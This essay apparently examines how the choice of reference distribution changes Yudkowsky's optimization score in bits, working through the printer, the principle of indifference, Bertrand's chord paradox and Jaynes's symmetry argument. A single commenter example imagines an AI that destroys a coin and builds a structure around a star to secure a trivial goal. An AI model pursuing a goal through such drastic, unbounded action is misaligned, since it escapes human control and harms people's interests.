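# Choosing the reference distribution for measures of optimization: indifference, parametrization and maximum entropy

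## Why bits of optimization need a reference distribution

An optimizer is anything that pushes the world towards some outcomes and away from others, such as a person packing a suitcase, a chess program or natural selection. Several writers have proposed ways to measure how much optimization took place, and the best-known measure is in bits. It gives a result a higher score the less likely it is that chance alone would have done at least as well. What "chance" means here is defined by a probability distribution over the possible results, called the reference distribution. Two people who agree about what happened and how good it was can still arrive at very different scores because they use different reference distributions.

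### Outcomes, rankings, probabilities and bits

The outcome space is the set of all results treated as possible. For a chess game, it might contain three outcomes (win, draw, loss), or an astronomical number if the exact final position matters. A preference ordering ranks these outcomes from worse to better, with ties allowed. The ordering may belong to an agent, or an observer may supply it, as when an engineer ranks the ways of assembling a car by how well the car would run. The ordering doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another, so it would stay the same if the best outcome became a thousand times more valuable.

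A probability measure assigns to every set of outcomes a number between 0 and 1. The whole space gets 1, and the probability of a union of non-overlapping sets is the sum of their probabilities. When there are finitely many outcomes, each can have its own probability, and the probability of a set is the sum over its members. Continuous quantities need a density, a curve whose area over a range is the probability of that range. If a bus is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten minutes, the density is 0.1 per minute, and the probability of waiting two minutes or less is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The probability of waiting exactly two minutes is zero, so with continuous outcomes only the probabilities of ranges are useful.

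Bits are a way of writing small probabilities. A probability p corresponds to −log₂ p bits, which is the number of times you must halve 1 to reach p. Three heads in a row from a fair coin has probability 1/8, or 3 bits, and a one-in-a-million chance is about 19.9 bits.

### Yudkowsky's definition

The score comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that gives it as a recipe. Put a measure on the space of outcomes, or just count them if the space is finite. Collect every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one that came about; this collection is the target set. Find what share of the whole space the target set takes up, then take the reciprocal of that share and its base-2 logarithm. In symbols, with p for the reference distribution and x for the outcome achieved:

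OP(x) = −log₂ p(all outcomes at least as good as x)

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes, with no ties in the ranking. If the optimizer brings about the best one, the target set has one member and probability 1/8, so the score is 3 bits. The second best has a target set of two, with probability 1/4, and scores 2 bits. The fourth best scores 1 bit, since half of the outcomes are at least as good. The worst scores 0 bits, since every outcome is at least as good.

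A random draw from the eight scores about 1.09 bits on average, the mean over all eight ranks, so we should expect a score of about one bit even without any optimization.

The definition counts all outcomes at least as good as the actual one because the improbability of the exact outcome would be useless as a measure of optimization. Any sequence of thirty fair coin flips has probability 2⁻³⁰, so every sequence would count as 30 bits of optimization. Ranking the outcomes by preference distinguishes a remarkable sequence from an ordinary one, but one can always invent, after the fact, a mind that wanted exactly the sequence that came up. The economist Robin Hanson raised this point in the comments, and Yudkowsky replied that attributing a preference is justified only if it predicts something in advance. This requirement constrains the ordering but not the measure.

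Yudkowsky's second essay of the same autumn, *Measuring Optimization Power*, described the score as the improbability of the event "relative to some prior measure that describes the unoptimized probabilities", or equivalently, how surprised you would be by the result if you believed that no optimizer was around. This requires more than counting arrangements. The first essay compares a Toyota Corolla with a random arrangement of its roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and nearly all such arrangements are not vehicles of any kind. But without car makers, the atoms would not have been randomly arranged, since most of them would have been ore in the ground. The Corolla is very improbable under either distribution, but the two need not give the same number of bits.

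The ambiguity remains in the LessWrong wiki's entry on the subject, also called *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026. The entry explains a one-in-a-million solution as one that would take a million "random / unoptimized tries" to match. An earlier version had only "random tries", and Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong writer, had asked in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) what exactly those were.

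People who read the score as a measure of surprise may also treat it as evidence. Yudkowsky holds that highly optimized results are strong evidence for the processes that produce them. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out a gap in this argument. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and we find a result worth 10. Chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries, but the result is still evidence against an optimizer, because an optimizer would have done far better. The score measures only how likely a result at least this good is without an optimizer, so using it as evidence also requires knowing what an optimizer would be likely to produce.

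### Scores for separate systems add

Probabilities of independent events multiply, so their logarithms add. If an optimizer hits a target of probability 1/4 in one system (2 bits) and a target of probability 1/8 in another (3 bits), the probability of doing as well in both by chance is 1/32, which is 5 bits. This additivity is much of the attraction of a logarithmic score, because it lets one score part of the world without first describing everything else.

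The scores of two systems add under two conditions. First, the target set for the pair must consist of the cases that are at least as good in both systems. This fails if the optimizer cares about a total. Suppose each system has eight outcomes, with values 0 to 7, and the optimizer reaches 6 in the first and 7 in the second, for a total of 13. The separate scores are 2 and 3 bits, but three of the 64 combinations reach 13 or more (6 and 7, 7 and 6, 7 and 7), so the pair scores log₂(64/3), or about 4.4 bits, instead of 5. Second, the systems must be independent under the reference distribution. If two switches are wired so that they always match, setting both to "on" is worth one bit, whereas setting two unconnected switches to "on" is worth two.

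Adding bits also means that repetition raises the total. Another commenter on the second essay imagined a machine that always solves an eight-state puzzle. Its total is 3 bits after one puzzle and 6 bits after two, although the machine has not become any better at puzzles. The commenter proposed using the running total to measure the optimization exerted, and the expected score per attempt to measure the machine's power.

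### The printer

An agent has to print a non-negative whole number and prefers smaller numbers, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle up to ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible outputs and none of the others is as good, so with equal weights the score is log₂ 10¹⁰, or about 33.2 bits. If the printer can handle up to twenty digits, the agent still prints 0, but the score is about 66.4 bits. The task is no harder and the output is the same, but the agent could have printed many more numbers that are worse. Each further digit adds about 3.3 bits. With no limit on the digits, equal weights give no score, because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1.

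Readers of the 2008 essay objected along these lines almost immediately. Shane Legg, who had worked on formal definitions of machine intelligence, observed that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find. Phil Goetz gave an example similar to the printer, pointing out that widening the range or adding dimensions doesn't make it harder to find the shortest vector. Tim Tyler complained that the score seemed "more a function of the size of the problem space than anything else", and that it did not depend on the number of trials or any other usual measure. He suggested calling it a "factor", because "power" implied something useful.

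Yudkowsky had already answered Legg by distinguishing three things that the objection conflates. The first is how hard a problem feels. The second is how improbable the achieved result would be without optimization, which is all that the bits are supposed to measure. The third is intelligence, for which one would divide the bits by the time, computing power and other resources spent. His example was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. After building it, its programmers could win games by pressing a button, but the machine still steered each game into the small set of positions in which it had won.

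This defence of the definition works, but it means that an easy task can earn arbitrarily many bits and a hard one very few. One commenter on the second essay described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. It vaporizes the coin, then builds a structure around a star to power an endless check that the coin is gone, and earns about one bit. In the discussion under Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power*, someone compared two problems that can be set up to have the same chance of being solved by guesswork. The first is to find the number that, added to a given number, makes a given sum. The second is to find true-or-false values that make a complicated logical formula true. A pocket calculator can solve the first, but nobody knows an efficient general method for the second. Solving either one earns the same number of bits, so bits are little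 help in judging how clever an algorithm is.

The distinction between effort and improbability does not answer the second part of Tyler's complaint. Even as a measure of improbability, the printer's score doubled because of a specification that made no difference to anything the agent did. This happened because the reference distribution weighted all outcomes equally. If it instead gives probability 1/2 to the number 0, 1/4 to 1, 1/8 to 2 and so on, printing 0 scores one bit on both the ten-digit and the twenty-digit printer, to any precision that matters. The printer's size affects the score only through the probability that the reference distribution gives to the extra numbers.

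In his reply to Legg, Yudkowsky wrote that one could replace the equiprobable measure with another, "but at that point you're bringing your own intelligence into the problem". Someone looking for lost keys starts with the likeliest places, which is already something like using a measure with most of its weight on a few spots. A solution seems obvious to us when our own minds give it high probability, so it scores low by that measure. But equal weights are also a choice, because someone has to decide what counts as an outcome and where the list of outcomes ends.

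The definition does not restrict the choice of reference distribution, so even when the outcome, the ranking and therefore the target set are fixed, the score s can be any number from zero upwards. A distribution that spreads a total probability of 2⁻ˢ over the target set and the remaining 1 − 2⁻ˢ over everything else gives a score of s. The best of the eight outcomes, for example, scores 3 bits under equal weights, 1 bit if the reference distribution gives it a probability of one half, 10 bits at 1/1,024, and zero if it is certain. The only exception is the worst outcome, whose target set is the whole space and which scores zero under every distribution. A figure in bits therefore means something only together with its reference distribution, and it can be no better justified than that distribution.

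There are five main candidates for the reference distribution. The oldest is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour one over another. It runs into Bertrand's paradox when the same continuous outcomes can be described by different variables. The physicist Edwin Jaynes chose the distribution that stays the same under the changes that leave the problem the same, such as rotations or rescalings. The maximum-entropy method takes the most spread-out distribution that fits what one knows. A default distribution describes what would happen if the optimizer were absent or did nothing. The last candidate puts the randomness in the agent's actions rather than directly in the outcomes. For example, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares an agent's behaviour with a policy that picks actions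 uniformly at random.

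## The principle of indifference and Bertrand's paradox

The principle of indifference, the oldest way to choose a reference distribution, requires only a list of outcomes with no known reason to favour one over another. The French mathematician Laplace built the whole theory of chance on this rule in his *Essay on probabilities*. He reduced events to equally possible cases, meaning cases we are equally undecided about, and defined the probability of an event as the number of favourable cases divided by the total number of cases. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the rule its usual name in 1921. In his version, if we know no reason to assert one of several alternatives rather than another, they have equal probabilities relative to that knowledge. The philosopher of science John Norton notes in *Problems for Probability* that Keynes immediately added that the rule may lead to contradictions.

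The principle works best with a finite set of outcomes that we can swap without changing anything we know. Suppose we know only that a die has six faces, numbered 1 to 6. Swapping the labels 2 and 5 would leave us with exactly the same problem, so these two faces must have the same probability. This holds for every pair of faces, and the six probabilities add up to 1, so each is 1/6. We can't swap the cases "2" and "not 2" in this way, because "not 2" contains five faces. *What makes a probability question well defined part II*, a post on LessWrong, contrasts the answer of 1/6 with the tempting mistake of treating these as two equal cases, which gives the 2 a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to every other face, for a total of 3.

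The principle can even yield correct predictions. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon asked how often a needle will touch a line if it falls on a floor with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. If every distance from the needle's point to the nearest line gets equal weight, and so does every angle, the answer is 1/π, or about 32%. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen reports in *Indifference*, a chapter of his 1989 book on laws and symmetry, that experiments have agreed with this very well.

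Buffon's calculation also assumes that distance and angle are independent. Van Fraassen counts this as a separate part of the principle, which is to treat two quantities as unconnected unless there is a reason to think they are connected. This rule never conflicts with equal weights. If one dial can point anywhere from 0 to 10 and another anywhere from 0 to 100, giving equal weights to equal intervals on each dial and multiplying gives the same result as giving equal weights to equal areas of the 10-by-100 rectangle of joint settings. Under the principle, the optimization scores of two systems therefore automatically satisfy one of the two conditions for adding up.

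### Counting outcomes

When there are finitely many outcomes, Yudkowsky says to count them. This applies the principle of indifference to optimization, because counting gives every listed outcome the same weight.

Astronomers made similar calculations long before anyone measured optimization. In the 1730s Daniel Bernoulli wanted to show that the layout of the solar system was no accident. The six known planets all orbit within 7.5 degrees of the plane of the sun's equator. Taking 90 degrees as the largest possible tilt, he gave each planet a 1/12 chance of lying so close, and all six together a chance of 1/12⁶, about 3 in 10 million. Buffon made a similar argument from the angles between the planets' orbits. He took 180 degrees as the maximum, because a planet can also orbit in the opposite direction, and compared five planets with the sixth, which gave 1/24⁵, about 1 in 10 million. In bits,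 Bernoulli's figure is 21.5 and Buffon's is 22.9. Both men gave equal weights to equal angles, but their figures differ because they assumed different sets of possibilities.

The same thing happens with a short list of outcomes. If a game of chess can end in a win, a draw or a loss, then counting each outcome equally gives a win log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If losses are split into loss by checkmate, loss by resignation and loss on time, there are five outcomes, and a win is worth 2.32 bits. If wins are split in this way instead, three of the five outcomes are wins, and winning is worth only 0.74 bits. Dividing failures more finely therefore raises the number of bits assigned to a success, and dividing successes more finely lowers it, even though the player has done nothing different.

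Ignorance gives no reason to prefer one of these lists over the others. Anyone who is truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is just as ignorant about their subdivisions and combinations, as the probability theorist Terrence Fine argued in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*. The principle therefore applies to all of the lists, with different results.

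### The cube factory

Continuous outcomes cannot be counted, so the extended principle gives equal ranges equal probability. For example, a length is as likely to fall between 0 and 1 cm as between 1 and 2 cm.

Van Fraassen illustrates the problem with a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If all edge lengths from 0 to 2 cm are equally likely, the probability that a cube has an edge of 1 cm or less is 1/2. But an edge of 1 cm or less is equivalent to a face area of at most 1 cm², out of a possible 4 cm², so treating all areas as equally likely gives 1/4. It is also equivalent to a volume of at most 1 cm³, out of a possible 8 cm³, so treating all volumes as equally likely gives 1/8.

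Suppose a machinist wants cubes as small as possible and produces one with an edge of exactly 1 cm. The ranking of cubes and the target set are the same whether we measure edge length, face area or volume. Yet the score is 1 bit with equal weights on edge length, 2 bits with equal weights on face area and 3 bits with equal weights on volume.

This happens because squaring and cubing stretch the top of the range more than the bottom. Edges from 0 to 1 cm and from 1 to 2 cm span equal lengths, but the volumes run from 0 to 1 cm³ and from 1 to 8 cm³. Equal weights on volume therefore put most of the probability on large cubes, with half of it on edges above 1.59 cm.

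The pattern is general. Let x lie between 0 and L, and let the target be every value from 0 up to a. If we describe the outcomes by xᵏ instead, for some positive k, the possible values run from 0 to Lᵏ and the target runs from 0 to aᵏ. With equal weights on xᵏ, the probability of the target is aᵏ/Lᵏ = (a/L)ᵏ, so

bits = −log₂ (a/L)ᵏ = k × log₂(L/a)

Putting equal weights on xᵏ instead of x multiplies the bits by k. A cube with a 2 mm edge scores 3.3 bits by edge, 6.6 by area and 10.0 by volume, so the gaps in bits between the three scores are larger for more impressive results. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the paradox arises for every power of the length, including fractional ones. For the 1 cm cube, equal weights on the tenth power of the edge give 10 bits, and equal weights on its tenth root give a tenth of a bit. Few people would describe a cube by the tenth root of its edge,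 but the principle doesn't rule it out, so the principle allows any positive score.

The rule holds only for targets at the lower end of the range. If the machinist wants large cubes and makes one with a 1 cm edge, the target runs from 1 to 2 cm and the scores are 1, 0.42 and 0.19 bits, which reverses the order.

Inversely related variables cause the same trouble as powers. Norton's example is the colour of light, which we can describe by wavelength, from about 400 to 700 nanometres, or by frequency, from about 750 down to 430 terahertz. Suppose one painter wants the bluest light possible and gets 500 nanometres, while another wants the reddest and gets 600. With equal weights on wavelength, each result is in the best third of the range for that painter's goal and scores 1.58 bits. With equal weights on frequency, the painter who wanted blue scores 1.09 bits and the one who wanted red scores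 2.19.

### Random chords

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the classic case in 1888, and the philosopher Nicholas Shackel gives a careful modern account of it in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle. If a chord, a straight line across the circle, is drawn at random, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle?

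The length of a chord depends only on its distance from the centre. In a circle of radius 1, the sides of the triangle are 1/2 away from the centre, so a chord is longer than the side exactly when it passes within 1/2 of the centre. The probability that a chord passes within some distance d of the centre is just as easy to find. This becomes a case of optimization if a baker wants to halve a round cake with one straight cut and therefore prefers cuts that pass close to the centre.

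One way to get a random chord is to pick two random points on the circle and join them. By symmetry, we can fix the first point. The chord then makes some angle θ with the diameter through that point, and if all second endpoints are equally probable, so are all angles from −90 to 90 degrees. The chord passes the centre at distance |sin θ|, so it comes within d of the centre if θ is between −arcsin d and arcsin d. The probability of this is arcsin d divided by 90 degrees, which is (2/π) arcsin d in radians. For d = 1/2, arcsin d is 30 degrees, so the probability is 1/3.

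Another way is to draw a radius in a random direction and then draw the chord perpendicular to it at a random distance from the center. All distances from 0 to 1 are equally probable, so the chord comes within d of the center with probability d, which is 1/2 for d = 1/2.

One can also pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord whose midpoint is that point. The points within d of the centre form a circle of area πd², out of a total area of π, so the midpoint lies within d of the centre with probability d². For d = 1/2, this is 1/4.

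| Equal weights on | Probability of passing within d of the centre | Bits at d = 1/2 | Bits at d = 2⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| endpoints | (2/π) arcsin d | 1.58 | 10.65 |
| distance along a radius | d | 1 | 10 |
| midpoints | d² | 2 | 20 |

On a cake with a radius of 10 cm, a distance of 2⁻¹⁰ is about a tenth of a millimetre. A baker who cuts that close to the centre scores 10 bits under the radius construction, 10.65 under the endpoint construction and 20 under the midpoint construction. The endpoint and radius scores never differ by more than about 0.65 bits, because for small d the arcsine of d is nearly d, which leaves only the constant factor 2/π. The midpoint score is exactly twice the radius score. This follows from the rule for powers with k = 2, since the radius construction weights distances equally and the midpoint construction weights areas equally. Norton therefore thinks that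 the chords, though entertaining, reveal no deeper problem than simpler examples do.

Shackel thinks that the midpoint construction should be excluded because it gives the set of all diameters probability zero. Every diameter has the same midpoint, the centre of the circle, and a single point has no area. He objects that this set is too large to have probability zero, since the diameters together cover the whole disc. But all three formulas give zero at d = 0, so the diameters have probability zero under the other two constructions as well, and his argument, if it were sound, would exclude all three. Even if it excluded only the midpoint construction, the baker's score would still depend on the choice between endpoints and distances.

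### Outcome spaces without end

In all these cases there were too many ways to assign equal weights, but when the outcomes are all the whole numbers, there is no way. If each number had the same positive probability p, any collection of more than 1/p numbers would have a total probability above 1. If each had probability zero, the total would be zero instead of 1, because the probabilities of an endless list of separate outcomes must add up to the probability of the whole. The same argument rules out equal weights on an unbounded line, because the line can be cut into pieces 1 cm long, which would need equal probabilities and are as numerous as the whole numbers.

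This is why the printer with no limit on its digits had no score. Using printers with more and more digits to approximate it doesn't give it one, because the score for printing 0 does not converge.

Some theorists avoid the problem by requiring probabilities to add up only over finite lists of outcomes, not infinite ones. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, thought that nobody had really justified the stronger rule. Without it, each whole number can have probability zero while the whole set has probability 1. But this does not help measure optimization. Printing 0, 7 or a number with a billion digits would score infinitely many bits, since in each case only finitely many outcomes are at least as good, and their total probability is zero.

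An unbounded range can also be converted into a bounded one. For example, a distance x of zero or more can be replaced by x/(1+x), which lies between 0 and 1, where equal weights cause no problem. An archer who prefers to land close to a mark and misses by a thousandth of a metre then scores about 10 bits. But x²/(1+x²) also lies between 0 and 1, and equal weights on it give the same shot about 20 bits. Measuring the distance in centimetres also changes the score, because the 1 in the formula then stands for a centimetre instead of a metre. With x/(1+x), the score falls from about 10 bits to about 3.5.

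### The argument laid out

Shackel reconstructs Bertrand's reasoning about the chords as an argument against the principle. Slightly condensed, it runs as follows.

1. The question of how probable a longer chord is has a definite meaning and needs a single answer.
2. The set of chords has no natural measure of its own. To apply the principle, one must borrow a measure by describing each chord with numbers, such as its endpoints or its midpoint.
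3. There are at least three ways of doing this that make equally good geometrical sense, and they give different probabilities.
4. So the principle does not determine the answer.
5. But the principle is supposed to determine the answer to every such question.
6. So the principle is false.

Bertrand wrote that none of the three answers was false and none was exact, because the question was badly posed. He thought that "at random" is not a sufficient instruction when there are infinitely many cases. This amounts to denying premise 1, and one can develop the reply by splitting the question into several clearer ones, each with its own way of drawing a chord. The alternative is to deny premise 3 and argue that only one description fits the problem, as Jaynes did with a symmetry argument.

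Van Fraassen objects, and Shackel agrees, that splitting the question defeats the purpose of the principle of indifference. The principle was meant to turn an incompletely described problem into a definite one, so if someone has to tell us which variable gets equal weights, we no longer need it to find the probabilities. The same objection applies to bits. If a small cube scores "1 bit by edge, 3 bits by volume", the person who chose the variable has chosen the reference distribution.

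Shackel also considers escaping the conclusion by weakening premise 5. Perhaps the set of chords has one natural measure that we can't discover, so that the principle is true but we can't apply it. He grants that this is possible, but most people who want the principle want it as a guide to what to believe. Someone who has to put a number on the baker's cut likewise can't use a correct distribution that nobody can find.

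### Looking for a privileged partition

The most common way to save the principle is to restrict it to one preferred way of dividing up the possibilities, usually the finest. Norton illustrates this with two coins. They can show no heads, one head or two heads, and equal weights give each case probability 1/3. Most people will object that "one head" combines two cases, head-tail and tail-head, so there are four cases with probability 1/4 each. If someone wants two heads and gets them, the score is 2 bits with four cases and 1.58 bits with three.

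Norton replies that this seems right only because we imagine that someone tossed the coins fairly and independently. If they belong to a collector who wants visitors to see both sides, one head and one tail is nearly certain. The fourfold division is right for tosses because of how tosses work, but the principle was supposed to do without such information about the world.

Physics offers an example of this. Suppose two particles can each be in state A or state B, and we want the probability that both are in A. If we treat the particles as separate individuals, there are four arrangements and the answer is 1/4. If only the number of particles in each state matters, there are three arrangements and the answer is 1/3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, both ways of counting have a place in physical theory, but counting three arrangements is correct for photons, while counting four is correct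 for no known particle. Electrons follow a third rule, under which two cannot share a state. Physicists could not have worked out in advance which partition to use for which particle.

Continuous outcomes have no finest partition, since every range divides into smaller ranges. One could stop at the smallest differences anyone can measure, but these depend on the instrument. Suppose the cube factory measures edges with a ruler marked in millimetres. The ruler has 20 steps up to 2 cm, and 10 of them are at or below 1 cm, so the small cube scores 1 bit. A kitchen scale accurate to a gram would distinguish about 63 weights, of which about 8 belong to cubes with edges of 1 cm or less, so the same cube would score about 3 bits.

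Even a finite space can have several partitions with no reason to prefer one over another. Norton draws a diamond-shaped board of 13 squares, with 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 squares in its rows and likewise in its columns. Someone has chosen one square, and we don't know how. We might give each row a probability of 1/5, or each column. The top and bottom squares are each a whole row, so with equal rows each has probability 1/5. Both lie in the middle column, which must then have a probability of at least 2/5, so the columns can't also have 1/5 each. Turning the board by 90 degrees swaps rows and columns, so there is no reason to prefer either. An agent that wants the top square and gets it scores 2.32 bits with equal rows and 3.70 bits with equal squares. With equal columns, it scores 4.64 bits if the five squares in the middle column share that column's probability equally.

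In this example, a defender of the finest partition can insist that the squares are equally probable. But if all the finest alternatives must have the same probability, it is hard to see how anyone could learn from experience.

Three switches, each on or off, illustrate the problem. If their eight possible arrangements each have probability 1/8, finding that the first switch is on does not change the probability that the third is on. Likewise, with a million equally likely switches, the last is still on with probability 1/2 after the other 999,999 are found to be on. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap preferred to give equal weights to the possible numbers of switches that are on (none, one, two or three) and then to divide each weight equally among the arrangements with that number. Finding the first switch on then raises the probability that the third is on from 1/2 to 2/3. Carnap's choice makes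 learning possible but gives up equal weights on the finest partition, which consists of the individual arrangements. Turning all three switches on counts as 3 bits of optimization if the arrangements are equally likely and 2 bits under Carnap's distribution.

### Deriving the principle from evidence or caution

Other defenders try to derive the principle from a more basic one, usually that our confidence should follow our evidence. If the evidence bears in the same way on two possibilities, then we should be equally confident in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the worry that this argument is circular, since the most obvious way to say that evidence is balanced between possibilities is to say that it makes them equally probable.

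The cube factory leads to a contradiction even without probabilities. Suppose our evidence is balanced between edges of 0–1 cm and edges of 1–2 cm. Then it is balanced between face areas of 0–1 cm² and 1–4 cm². But if we are as ignorant about areas as we are about edges, it is also balanced between 0–1 cm² and 1–2 cm². The evidence therefore supports 1–2 cm² exactly as well as 1–4 cm², even though the larger range includes 2–4 cm², which is twice as wide as 1–2 cm².

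At least one of the two judgments of balance must be mistaken, so a defender can blame that judgment rather than the principle. But the principle is then of no use until we find out which judgment is mistaken, and people who know nothing about the factory's machines cannot tell.

Norton draws the opposite conclusion. He keeps the idea that possibilities our reasons can't distinguish deserve the same treatment, but gives up the assumption that this treatment must be a probability. In complete ignorance, he argues, every outcome or combination of outcomes that is neither certain nor impossible has the same level of support. "One head" has no more support than "head, then tail". This is consistent, but a reference distribution of this kind would be useless for scoring, because a target set with one outcome would count the same as a target set with half of them. Critics who represent ignorance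 by a range of probabilities face a similar problem. If the probability of the target could be anything from 0 to 1, its score could be anything from zero to infinity.

*An empirical approach to symmetry and probability* argues against deriving probabilities from symmetry without evidence. It attributes our success with coins and dice to what experience has taught us about them, and concludes that symmetries we can recognise in advance need never constrain our probabilities, even our initial ones. On this view, a fair die is poor support for the principle of indifference, since we already know a great deal about dice.

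The remaining defence is that equal weights are the cautious choice because they minimise the worst-case penalty. Suppose you assign probabilities to n alternatives and incur a penalty of −log₂ of the probability you gave to the one that happens. At least one alternative must have a probability of 1/n or less, so the worst possible penalty is at least log₂ n. Equal weights keep it at exactly log₂ n, and every other distribution has a larger worst-case penalty.

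The argument is valid, and it has a direct counterpart for optimization. Suppose someone must fix the reference distribution before learning how the optimizer ranks the n outcomes. Achieving the top-ranked outcome then scores −log₂ of that outcome's probability. The uniform distribution is the only one that guarantees a score of at most log₂ n, whichever outcome is ranked top.

But caution doesn't determine what the n alternatives are. A cautious person who sorts cubes into two classes by edge length gives the 1 cm target a probability of 1/2, and one who sorts them into four classes by area gives it 1/4. It is also unclear why the worst case should matter so much. We know before a chess game starts that the player wants to win, so a guarantee that covers every possible ranking includes rankings we can already rule out, such as those that favor losing.

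## Choosing the distribution by symmetry: Jaynes's transformation groups

Bertrand's question about the random chord seems to have three answers: 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4. Shackel argues that a defender of the principle of indifference can reply in only two ways. One is the "Distinction strategy", which treats the question as a mixture of several clear problems, each with a single answer. The philosopher Louis Marinoff took this approach in 1994. The other is the "Well-posing strategy", which treats the question as one clear problem with one right answer, as Jaynes did in 1973. The choice between them affects how optimization is scored. If Jaynes is right, the description of the task is enough to determine how many bits a well-centred cut scores, whereas on Marinoff's view someone must also specify how a random cut is made.

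Marinoff distinguished seven versions of Bertrand's question according to how the chord is generated, for example by a procedure on, inside or outside the circle, and he allowed that there might be infinitely many. Shackel replies that several answers need not mean several questions. Asking the way to the bank is ambiguous if "bank" could mean a riverbank or a place that keeps money, but not merely because several routes lead there. In his view, Bertrand asked about random choice in general, and the principle of indifference should handle our ignorance of the method like any other ignorance. Equal weights on the three classical methods would give (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/3 = 13/36, or 1.47 bits. But there are infinitely many methods and infinitely many ways to weight them, so the paradox recurs when we choose the weights.

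### Jaynes's derivation

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, imagined someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor and counting only the straws that cross it. He asked which distribution describes our knowledge if we know nothing else. His rule was that people in the same state of knowledge must assign the same probabilities. The problem doesn't specify which way the observer faces, how big the circle is or exactly where it lies, so the answer, if there is one, can't depend on them. Jaynes called this indifference between problems. He thought indifference between events was dangerous because it relies on intuition about which events are equally possible.

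Jaynes applied the rule the same way each time. He wrote one equation relating two observers' descriptions, which holds whatever the probabilities are, and another requiring the observers to use the same function because they know the same things. Together, the two equations restrict which function they can use.

Let f(r, θ) be the probability per unit area that the midpoint of the chord lies at distance r from the centre in direction θ.

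**Rotation.** Suppose a second observer is turned by an angle α relative to the first. A midpoint at angle θ for the first is at θ − α for the second, so the second observer's density g satisfies f(r, θ) = g(r, θ − α). Since neither direction is special, g and f must be the same function, so f can't depend on θ. All three classical constructions satisfy this condition.

**Scale.** Draw a smaller circle with the same centre, whose radius is a times the original radius R. A straw that crosses the small circle also crosses the large one, and its chords in the two circles have the same midpoint. The density h for the small circle is therefore f restricted to the small circle and rescaled so that its total is 1. But the small circle poses the same problem as the large one, only shrunk, so a²h(ar) = f(r). Combining the two equations gives

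a² f(ar) = 2π f(r) ∫₀^{aR} f(u) u du

The solutions are f(r) = q r^{q−2} / (2πR^q), where q can be any positive constant. For a circle of radius 1, a chord then passes within d of the centre with probability d^q. This is the same power rule as in the cube factory, with q in place of k. Equal weights on distance along a radius correspond to q = 1, and equal weights on midpoints correspond to q = 2.

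The endpoint construction does not have this form, so it is excluded. Under that construction, a third of all chords are longer than the triangle's side. But among the chords that also cross a concentric circle half as wide, 48% have a segment inside the smaller circle that is longer than the side of that circle's inscribed triangle. Two equally ignorant observers would therefore get different answers if they looked at different circles.

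**Translation.** If we move the circle sideways by a distance b, a straw whose midpoint was at (r, θ) has its midpoint at a distance |r − b cos θ| from the new centre. The straws are the same, so each set of straws must have the same probability whichever circle we use to describe it. For the remaining densities, the weight of a small range of distances and directions is proportional to r^{q−1}, so we need r^{q−1} = |r − b cos θ|^{q−1} for all r and θ, which is true only if q = 1. With q = 2, straws would be sparse near the centre of the circle and dense near its edge, and this can't hold for every position of the circle.

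This leaves f(r) = 1/(2πRr), which makes every distance from the centre equally likely, so the probability of a long chord is 1/2. Jaynes pointed out that translation invariance alone determines this result, and scale invariance serves as a check. If the two requirements had conflicted, he would have concluded that the problem had no solution. Under his distribution, a baker who cuts within 2⁻¹⁰ of the centre scores 10 bits, not 10.65 or 20.

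### What the straws test

Jaynes argued that a clumsy thrower should produce the frequencies his distribution predicts. If straws do not follow that distribution, they must follow different distributions on different circles, and someone too clumsy to be sure of hitting a circle is certainly too clumsy to treat neighbouring circles differently. He did not think that symmetry could guarantee these frequencies for every thrower, since a precise machine could toss straws in any pattern.

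Jaynes and Charles Tyler tested this by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a circle five inches across. They sorted the chords from 128 successful tosses into ten classes by length, and Jaynes called the fit to the predicted distribution embarrassingly good. The sample was large enough to distinguish between the classical answers. If half of all chords are long, 128 tosses should give about 64 long ones, with a standard deviation of about 6, while answers of 1/3 and 1/4 predict about 43 and 32.

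The experiment tests whether a person tossing straws is clumsy in the way Jaynes assumed, not whether ignorance alone produces frequencies. Jaynes said the same about cards. The statement of a poker problem does not mention the initial order of the deck, so the answer must be the same for all 52! orders, which makes all hands equally probable. If the hands don't come up equally often, we conclude that someone shuffled badly. A cheat who deals himself a royal flush scores 19.3 bits under this distribution, and the figure is meaningful because we know he replaced an honest shuffle.

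Di Porto and colleagues (2010), in *Bertrand's paradox*, argued that a physically meaningful version of the experiment needs straws of finite length, and Liu and Adams (2018), in *Experimental tests of Bertrand's question and the Duhem-Quine problem*, measured how much the length matters. They photographed 3,600 throws, added circles of various sizes to the images by computer, and counted only straws that crossed the edge of a circle twice. Their formula gives a long chord a probability of 0.49 when the circle's diameter is 11% of the straw's length, but only 0.36 when it is 72%. The probability falls because a straw must stick out on both sides of the circle to be counted, and long chords leave a short straw less room to do so. The measurements agreed reasonably well with the formula, except when the circle was almost as wide as the straw was long.

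The probability reaches 1/2 only in the limit of infinitely long straws. One could instead extend each fallen straw into a full line, and Liu and Adams infer that Jaynes must have assumed this. So even in the straw experiment, the answer depends on how throws are counted, which Bertrand's question does not specify.

### The same symmetries with other answers

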